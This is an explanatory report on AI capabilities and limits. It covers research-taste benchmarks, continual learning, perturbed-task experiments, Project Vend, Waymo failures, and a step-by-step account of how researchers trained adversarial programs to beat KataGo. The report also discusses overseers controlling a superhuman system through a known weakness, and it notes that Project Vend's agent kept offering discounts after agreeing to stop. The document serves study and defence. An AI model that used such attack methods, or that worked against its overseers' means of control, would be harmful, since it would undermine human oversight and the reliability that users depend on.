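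This report counts a new code or proof technique as an invention even if every ingredient is old, so the best systems of late 2026 probably have some capacity for invention. How much is unclear, partly because nobody can identify the new ideas in a proof they can't follow. Williams considers it too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere.

Results on elliptic curves better fit the older picture of AI as a tireless user of known methods. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its *rank* measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians most want to know whether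 ranks can grow without limit, which remains an open question. More records of this kind can't settle it, because a curve of rank 32 is compatible with a maximum of 33. That would take a different approach, which the searches have not produced.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Someone else had posed all of these problems. Much of a researcher's work is deciding what to try next, and the results of two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on how well models do this.

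In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. The researchers also recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, so it would need about 100 hours of computing to reach a result that took them 230. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, which would make the models of that December around a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts.

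*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. The standard error was about 5 points, so the best model scored only about two standard errors above the 50 percent expected from random guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

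The main difference between TasteVal and TASTE is probably feedback. In TasteVal, a model that picks a poor experiment sees the result and can choose a better one next. In TASTE, it has to predict from a description, without running anything. A chemist who is good at deciding what to do after each failed reaction could still be poor at refereeing grant applications. TasteVal also measures progress on a task, while TASTE measures agreement with experts who do not fully agree with each other. A low TASTE score could therefore mean that a model has bad judgement or that it has different preferences, and it would take a few years of results from the proposals to tell which.

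People also find it hard to predict which research will succeed. Mowshowitz shows that forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 just before the announcement. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

### Why fixed weights make a poor apprentice

Suppose a company uses a model to handle insurance claims. In the first week, a supervisor tells it that one repair garage always overstates water damage. Because the model's weights are fixed, it will accept the garage's estimates again in the next session unless the harness has saved a note.

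When a new claim arrives, the harness searches its file of notes and adds any relevant entry to the context. This works well for facts that someone can write down and find again under an obvious heading, but less well for an experienced handler's sense that a claim is odd, which may come from thousands of cases and have no heading. Notes can also become outdated. If the garage changes owners, the old note will keep misleading the model until somebody deletes it.

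The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* centres on this problem. Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with routine editing, and found that they did reasonable work but didn't get better at it as a human assistant would. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never played and could not learn to play from instructions alone. Patel grants that models can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but says they mostly lose them when it ends.

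The comparison is strong for skills that are hard to describe. It is weaker for office work, where much of what a new employee learns is written down and the "next student" is already very skilled. Longer contexts and better notes should keep narrowing the gap there.

### What happens when developers update the weights

The model could instead be trained on what happens at work, but this can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training damages old abilities. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Let the model's answer be $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$.

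- The old task has inputs (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. The model has learned $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, which is right.
- The new task has inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer 3. Training on it alone raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $w_2$ has no effect on this answer.
- The model now answers 4 on the old task.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Training on the new task alone does not favor those weights, so developers often mix old examples into the new training. This helps, but developers must keep suitable examples of everything the model should still be able to do, and no one has a complete list of what a large model can do.

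In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. They taught a model the facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights, and by 71 percent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Their own method uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that a new fact activates unusually strongly. With this method, the model learned just as much and its score fell by only 11 percent. This is a large improvement, but losing a tenth of its general knowledge with each batch of facts would still be a serious problem over a year.

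The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared training a model to copy example answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. When both methods reached the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning caused a smaller loss of performance on old tasks. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, so the model forgets less. But it needs a reliable reward, which many jobs don't provide.

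In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write notes on a passage and list its implications, then trained the model on what it had written. The model later answered 47.0 percent of questions about the passages correctly without seeing the text, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the raw text. But as the researchers trained it on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones declined.

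These experiments are fairly small, and the leading companies may have better unpublished methods. Still, the experiments show that neural networks can learn after release. The unsolved problem is updating them many times in a row, cheaply, without needing someone to check what each update has broken.

### How much experience people and models need

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is deeper than memory. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. He also described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought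 models are like the first student, but more extreme.

Language models train on far more data than children receive. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest for training language models on little text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. If one token counts as one word, the Llama 3 models received more than 100,000 times as much data.

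One reply is that people do not start from nothing, because their brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years to see and move, so a model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent to have shaped how our brains evolved. People still learn those quickly, which suggests that they have a better general method of learning than models do.

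That answer has some force, but the model also learns much more than the child. The child learns one or two languages and a little about the world, while the model learns dozens of languages, law, organic chemistry and much else. This breadth explains some of the extra text, but it is unlikely to account for the whole factor of 100,000.

A better reply is that a model can be inefficient in training and still learn quickly in use, as GPT-6 Astra did in unfamiliar games. Sutskever's driving student also starts lessons with sixteen years of earlier experience.

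Slow learning also matters less when many copies can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a model each work for one day, they collect about 27 years of experience. Patel argues that a model that could learn on the job and combine the lessons of all its copies would be learning nearly every job at once, and might become superintelligent without any further breakthrough in algorithms. But forgetting makes it difficult to combine those lessons. Copies also don't help with rare events, because if a firm merges once, there is only one merger to learn from.

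### An agent in charge of a shop

Running a small business involves many of these problems at once. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. It kept notes because the full history would not have fit in its context window.

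The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. An employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. The agent agreed and announced a plan to stop, but within days it was offering discounts again. It could evidently understand the criticism but did not keep applying it, much as weaker models in the card-sorting test went back to rules that feedback had already shown to be wrong.

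A second phase later in 2025 went better. Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and costs, and made it follow procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before it replied. Weeks with losses became uncommon. People did most of the learning between the two phases, by noticing what had gone wrong and changing the system. That may be satisfactory for a shop, but it makes the results poor evidence of what an agent would learn without human supervision.

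One shop, with staff who enjoyed trying to trick it, is a small sample, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The models, the tools and the procedures all changed, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

### From proofs to slower feedback

A proof checker can make a system useful even when most of its attempts fail. Suppose a system solves a certain problem in one of every thousand attempts. If a computer can check every attempt, 5,000 attempts give a better than 99 percent chance of finding a correct answer and knowing which one it is. Without a checker, the system's owner has to pick one attempt and will almost always be wrong, even though the system is equally capable. A proof therefore shows what a model can do together with a checker, and the model may do much worse in a field without one.

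The proof checker also helps during training, because developers can use it to reward correct proofs millions of times without asking a person to judge them. They can't train a model this way on decisions like choosing a new head of sales, because the company gets only one result, perhaps two years later, and can't tell whether a different candidate would have done better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, accepts the distinction but isn't much reassured by it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Both views allow a sharp division between work that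 a computer can check and work that it can't, but they differ on how much of the important work a computer can check.

A fair amount of harmful work gives quick, reliable feedback, as mathematics does. An attacker can run a piece of code and see whether it breaks into a test machine, and AI systems have already found weaknesses in cryptography, which is close to pure mathematics. Feedback is much slower and less reliable when persuading a board of directors over six months or hiding from investigators who change their methods. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about how well AI systems would do at tasks like hacking, but weak evidence about long-term persuasion or evading investigators.

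Even in mathematics, the checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. In one paper that Torres summarises, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so the computer's check did not verify the written argument. A business plan or a medical guideline usually has no formal version to check, which leaves readers with only the written argument to assess.

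## Experiments that alter familiar tasks, and attacks on superhuman Go programs

A model that answers every addition problem correctly may have a general method for adding or may have memorised many sums, and its score would be the same either way. To find out which, researchers change a task's surface or one of its rules while keeping the skill it requires, then measure how far the score falls. For example, they can replace the correct option in a multiple-choice medical question with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should still do well, because the diagnosis has not changed, but a model that only recognises the usual answer will probably pick a wrong option.

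Researchers usually tell the model what they have changed, so these tests are easier in that respect than games without instructions. They show whether a skill still works after a fairly small distribution shift.

### How a learner comes to rely on a misleading cue

Suppose a company trains a network to spot fraudulent invoices, using equal numbers of fraudulent and honest ones. Comparing each invoice with the delivery record would classify 85 percent of the examples correctly. Checking the day of the week would classify 95 percent correctly, because 95 percent of the fraudulent invoices were sent at weekends and 95 percent of the honest ones on weekdays.

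If the two clues go wrong independently, the day is right about 77 percent of the time when they disagree. The best rule for this data is therefore to follow the day and ignore the delivery record. If the company tests the network on invoices from the same collection, the test won't reveal the problem. But if the fraudsters start sending 95 percent of their invoices on weekdays, the network will catch only one fraudulent invoice in twenty, and its overall accuracy will fall to 50 percent, whereas following the delivery record would still have given 85 percent.

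The training worked as intended here, since it found the most accurate rule for its examples. The rulers in the skin-lesion photographs misled a network in the same way. In an extreme version of this, a language model can memorize the answers themselves. Melanie Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

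### Addition in base 9 and other altered tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four language models on 11 kinds of task, each in its usual form and in at least one altered form. One altered task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. The method of adding each column and carrying is the same as in base 10.

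The table gives some of GPT-4's results, in percent, when prompted to think step by step. The last column shows its results on a simpler question that checked whether it had understood the change, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

| Task | Change | Usual form | Altered form | Understood the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-digit addition | base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
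| Predicting a program's output | lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects on a map | north and south swap places | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
| Logical deduction | premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the chess task, so GPT-4 did barely better than chance, although it always knew where the pieces started.

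GPT-4's accuracy fell less when the altered task was more familiar. On arithmetic, it scored 60.2 percent in base 8 and 74.0 percent in base 16, both of which programmers often use, but 38.6 percent in base 9 and 56.5 percent in base 11. This suggests that the amount of practice mattered more than the difficulty of the problems.

Memory alone can't explain the results either. A large model could plausibly memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 still added four-digit numbers correctly 83.4 percent of the time in base 10, compared with 14.6 percent in base 9. It probably had a method for adding that depended heavily on base 10. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

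When the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained, but most of the missing skill came back without any change to the weights. This kind of adaptation is useful, but in practice it would depend on somebody noticing that the conditions had changed and supplying the examples.

### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

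The best-known experiment of this kind used GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 5,000 problems that needed the same steps as the originals. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. They tested 25 models, and the table gives the percentage scores of four.

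| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models often turned remarks into calculations in this way, for example by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. They concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to copy the steps they had seen in training.

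The part of the experiment that changed only names and numbers has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant change in only 8. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder for a model, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. For five of those eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under a different set of statistical assumptions.

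Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the problems with irrelevant remarks, where scores fell much further. A different weakness of those problems is that people might also get them wrong. Schoolchildren learn that every number in a test question is there for a reason, so some of them would probably subtract the small kiwis too. Another problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a sensible person could easily leave out the donated ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested only models, although they compare them unfavourably with schoolchildren.

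Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, models had to calculate what a customer should pay now, and were also told that prices had been 10 percent lower last year. The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, used last year's prices to calculate the total.

### Which effects shrank

Some of these weaknesses had mostly disappeared from stronger models by 2025. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters the same 100 school problems in several ways and by varying amounts. Irrelevant material still made the older GPT-4o-mini collapse, but not OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording. Very long contexts made GPT-4o-mini collapse too. The comparison with earlier experiments is rough because the prompts were different.

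The leading models of late 2026 are much newer than o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably do even better on school problems. The kiwi problem is therefore not good evidence of what they can't do now. But researchers have discussed these particular changes publicly for years, so success on them is weaker evidence of how models would handle changes that nobody has published.

Newer models are not always better at unfamiliar problems. *A2RBench* (2026) tests abstract reasoning and includes tasks that give symbols new meanings, to see whether models depend on the usual meanings. On a set of 108 tasks, GPT-5 scored higher than the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, probably because the models differed in how much they reasoned and what strategies they used.

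Even where scores fall, the cause may be difficulty rather than dependence on familiar cases. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, keep a hidden rule fixed and make the problem bigger, for instance by moving an object up to 30 squares instead of one. They suggest that a model whose score falls as the problem grows may not have mastered the rule. But a person who knows how to add will also make more mistakes adding 30 numbers than adding three.

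### Models whose whole training is known

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters to be sure which problems were new. The models learned two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, with the intermediate step written out.

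The models got everything right on combinations they had trained on. In one experiment, the researchers left a single combination out of the training data: moving the first letter to the end twice, which turns APPLE into PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models had practised this operation as both a first and a second step, but never twice in the same problem. When tested on the missing combination, they wrote the correct reasoning every time but gave the correct final answer in only 0.01 percent of cases.

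In another experiment, the models trained on the two different operations in one order and were then tested on them in the reverse order. Both orders give the same result, and the models always gave the right answer, but with the wrong steps. A supervisor who checked only the answers in this experiment, or only the reasoning in the previous one, would have found no errors.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a limit on how badly a model can do when conditions change:

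$$R_{test} \le \hat{R}_{train} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

- $R_{test}$ is the model's average loss (a measure of its errors) on the new cases, and $\hat{R}_{train}$ is its average loss on the training examples.
- $B$ is the largest loss possible on one case.
- $\Delta$ measures how different the two populations of cases are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.
- $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails to hold.

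If $B$ is 1, the training loss is 0.02, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is very large, the average loss on the new cases is at most about 0.22. The formula is reassuring when the change is small. When the two populations have nothing in common, it gives a limit of at least $2B$, which is higher than any possible loss. That limit is consistent with any result from complete failure to complete success, so the formula can't show that a model must fail on new problems.

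The experiments are good evidence that narrow training can produce a skill that looks general but isn't. They are weaker evidence about large language models, which are trained on thousands of kinds of operation instead of two. Zhao and colleagues did find that performance depended on similarity to the training data in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but those are still small.

The models also quickly learned the missing kind of problem when the researchers trained them further on data in which it made up just 0.015 percent. A developer who knows about a weakness like this can fix it easily, but finding it may be much harder, as the history of Go programs shows.

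### How researchers beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Like AlphaGo, it combines a search with a network that also estimates who is winning. *Visits* are the number of positions the search examines for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players.

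Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. The training worked as follows:

1. The attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would have made it an ordinary Go player.
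2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too soon, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

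The researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training had used. It found a different weakness. The attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

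More search helped surprisingly little. Even at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games. This is probably because the search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe in all of them, looking at more positions doesn't help until the search reaches the capture itself.

The attacker played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. But Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

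### Why nobody had noticed

Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Good players had little reason to try such a strategy, because it loses to any competent human. The strategy was also unlikely to arise in self-play, because KataGo trained against copies of itself, which misjudged the rings in the same way and so would not tend to attack them.

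Greater skill did not remove the problem and may have helped create this form of it, since the attacker that beat the strongest KataGo did not do well against a much earlier, weaker version.

KataGo's weights were frozen, so it could not learn from its losses, and an attacker who discovered the weakness once could use it to win reliably. A professional who lost a large ring in one game would probably be more careful in the next, but KataGo made the same kind of mistake in game after game. Its developers had to find the cause and retrain it.

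### How far the defences succeeded

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

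In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after more training and tested two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*, a different kind of network, in case the old kind was causing the problem. The table shows how often new attackers trained against each defence won. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

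| Program | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo with example positions, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| Same | new ring attack | 65,536 | 27 |
| Same | gift attack | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo with example positions, May 2024 | larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
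| Same | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81 |
| Same | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | new ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a sequence that depends on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the capture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input included a list of the moves that the rule excluded.

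The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained one almost never won once KataGo searched more. Attackers also needed more computation to reach a given success rate. But none of the defences stopped every new attack, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations much alike and about equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned about the particular rings in its training without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured.

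Tseng and colleagues think a full defence may still be possible, perhaps by training against many more attacks or against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest updating the program while attackers try to exploit it, a form of continual learning.

### Whether people are any better

People also do worse on altered tasks. Most adults would be slow at base-9 addition, and many would make mistakes. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could adapt given enough time, but they did not measure this. The altered-task experiments therefore show that models depend on familiar conditions, but not that models depend on them more than people do.

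The Go experiments include a comparison with humans, which the other experiments lack. Amateurs beat the attacker that defeated KataGo, and beginners can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training on large numbers of examples. A difficult test or an unclear question would not easily explain such a large difference.

However, KataGo is a narrow program that learned from self-play, and a language model that has read about Go, traps and deception might be more suspicious of a strange opponent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, although they chose Go because they expected the programs to be unusually robust, since they are far better than people and train against an opponent that is trying to win. The results are therefore strong evidence that superhuman skill need not bring reliability,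 but they don't show how often other kinds of systems fail.

### Rare failures and people who look for them

For someone who uses KataGo to study Go, the attacks don't matter much in practice, because a search through millions of games will turn up situations that ordinary users almost never meet. The program remained an excellent study tool after its weakness became public.

High average skill is a poor defence against attackers because it sets no limit on the worst case. Suppose a system fails in one of every million situations. A user who meets 1,000 ordinary situations has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who can create the right situation may see one every time. A bank or an army should therefore test its systems against people who are paid to break them.

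A weakness can be just as useful to an overseer. Overseers who know a situation that a system reliably misjudges may be able to stop it even when it is far more skilled than they are, as Pelrine beat Go programs that no professional could beat in a normal game. A skill-heavy system would be especially vulnerable, because it would be slow to recognise the trick and might not remember it afterwards.

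But the overseer may not find the weakness first. The attacker in the Go experiments needed only a copy of the program to practise on, not its weights. Someone with a similar open program could also develop an attack on it and then use that attack on a closed one. An attack transferred between programs on a small scale when the program trained against KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero without further training. The overseer can keep a weakness as a means of control only by not reporting it to developers, who could fix it, and that leaves the system open to anyone else who finds it.

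## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Attackers look for situations that a system handles badly. In ordinary use those situations arise by chance, so the number of failures depends on how often they arise. Suppose a system errs on 0.1 percent of familiar cases and 40 percent of unfamiliar ones. The table shows the expected errors in 100,000 cases when 1 percent are unfamiliar, and when a crisis raises that share to 10 percent.

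| | Normal conditions | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar cases | 99,000 | 90,000 |
| Failures among them | 99 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar cases | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures among them | 400 | 4,000 |
| All failures | 499 | 4,090 |

In normal conditions the system fails in about 0.5 percent of cases, and 400 of the 499 failures come from the 1 percent of cases that are unfamiliar. In the crisis, failures rise about eightfold, although the system has not changed. Further practice on familiar work would hardly help, because even a system that never erred on familiar cases would still have those 400 failures.

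A buyer who tried the system on 1,000 typical cases would see about five failures. Only about ten of the 1,000 cases would be unfamiliar, which is too few to estimate how badly the system does on unfamiliar cases.

Real cases differ in degree, and nobody has measured these percentages for a deployed system. Driverless taxis are useful for studying the pattern because their operators must report to regulators. The taxis also resemble a skill-heavy system within the single field of driving, since they crash less often than human drivers but still need human help in unusual situations.

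### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

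The cars could usually recognise a dark traffic light, and Waymo had designed them to treat it as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a remote worker a request for confirmation and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages and for the first few hours of this one. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

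This kind of queue can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally get 20. If requests rise to 80 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point will wait ten minutes, probably at an intersection.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 percent of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals and describes three cars that hindered emergency services, with one ambulance delayed by 40 minutes. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is hard to reconcile with Waymo's 829, and probably counts stops rather than cars. KQED's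 *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders.

The system had encountered single dark traffic lights before, but this time hundreds of cars requested confirmation simultaneously. A test with one car at one intersection would not have revealed the problem. Staffing and the rule for when cars should ask accounted for much of the failure, but better adaptation within the task would have helped. After a few dozen confirmations, a human dispatcher would have realised that the lights were out across the district and told the drivers to stop asking. Waymo's engineers have since added that step. They can now mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an alert.

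### The school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

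Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking a school bus, so the car moved off and passed the bus.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. The fault was in all 3,067 vehicles that could operate without a human driver. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it installed a change that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

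Weak adaptation is a poor explanation for this failure, because a school bus with its lights flashing is an ordinary sight. A change in one part of the software had disrupted a rule in another, much as new training can damage a neural network's old abilities. So a failure in a deployed AI system doesn't always show that the system can't handle new problems. Weak learning can still contribute to such failures indirectly, because developers have to keep updating a system that can't learn lasting lessons for itself, and each update may break something that used to work.

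### The overall safety record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had been in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent less frequent for Waymo's cars.

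Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports that other researchers can download. The comparison needs several adjustments. For example, people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for this. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look better. A moderate error in the method is unlikely to explain a nearly twentyfold difference.

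But these figures cover only crashes. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes might cause a death without touching another vehicle, and one that passes a school bus usually hits nobody. Very few of the 271 million miles were driven during power cuts, so the cars could do badly in every power cut without much effect on the average. The overall record matters more to a passenger going home on a normal evening, but a fire department preparing for an earthquake can learn more from the night of the blackout.

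### Handing the hard cases to people

Having the system pass unfamiliar cases to a person is a less effective remedy than one would expect, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers leave the operator with the parts of the job they could not work out how to automate, and the operator's skills fade for lack of practice. People are also bad at watching closely for hours when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

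In the example at the start of this section, a team that used to handle 100,000 cases would now see only the 1,000 unfamiliar ones. Its members had learned what normal looks like from the 99,000 easier cases, which new recruits would never see.

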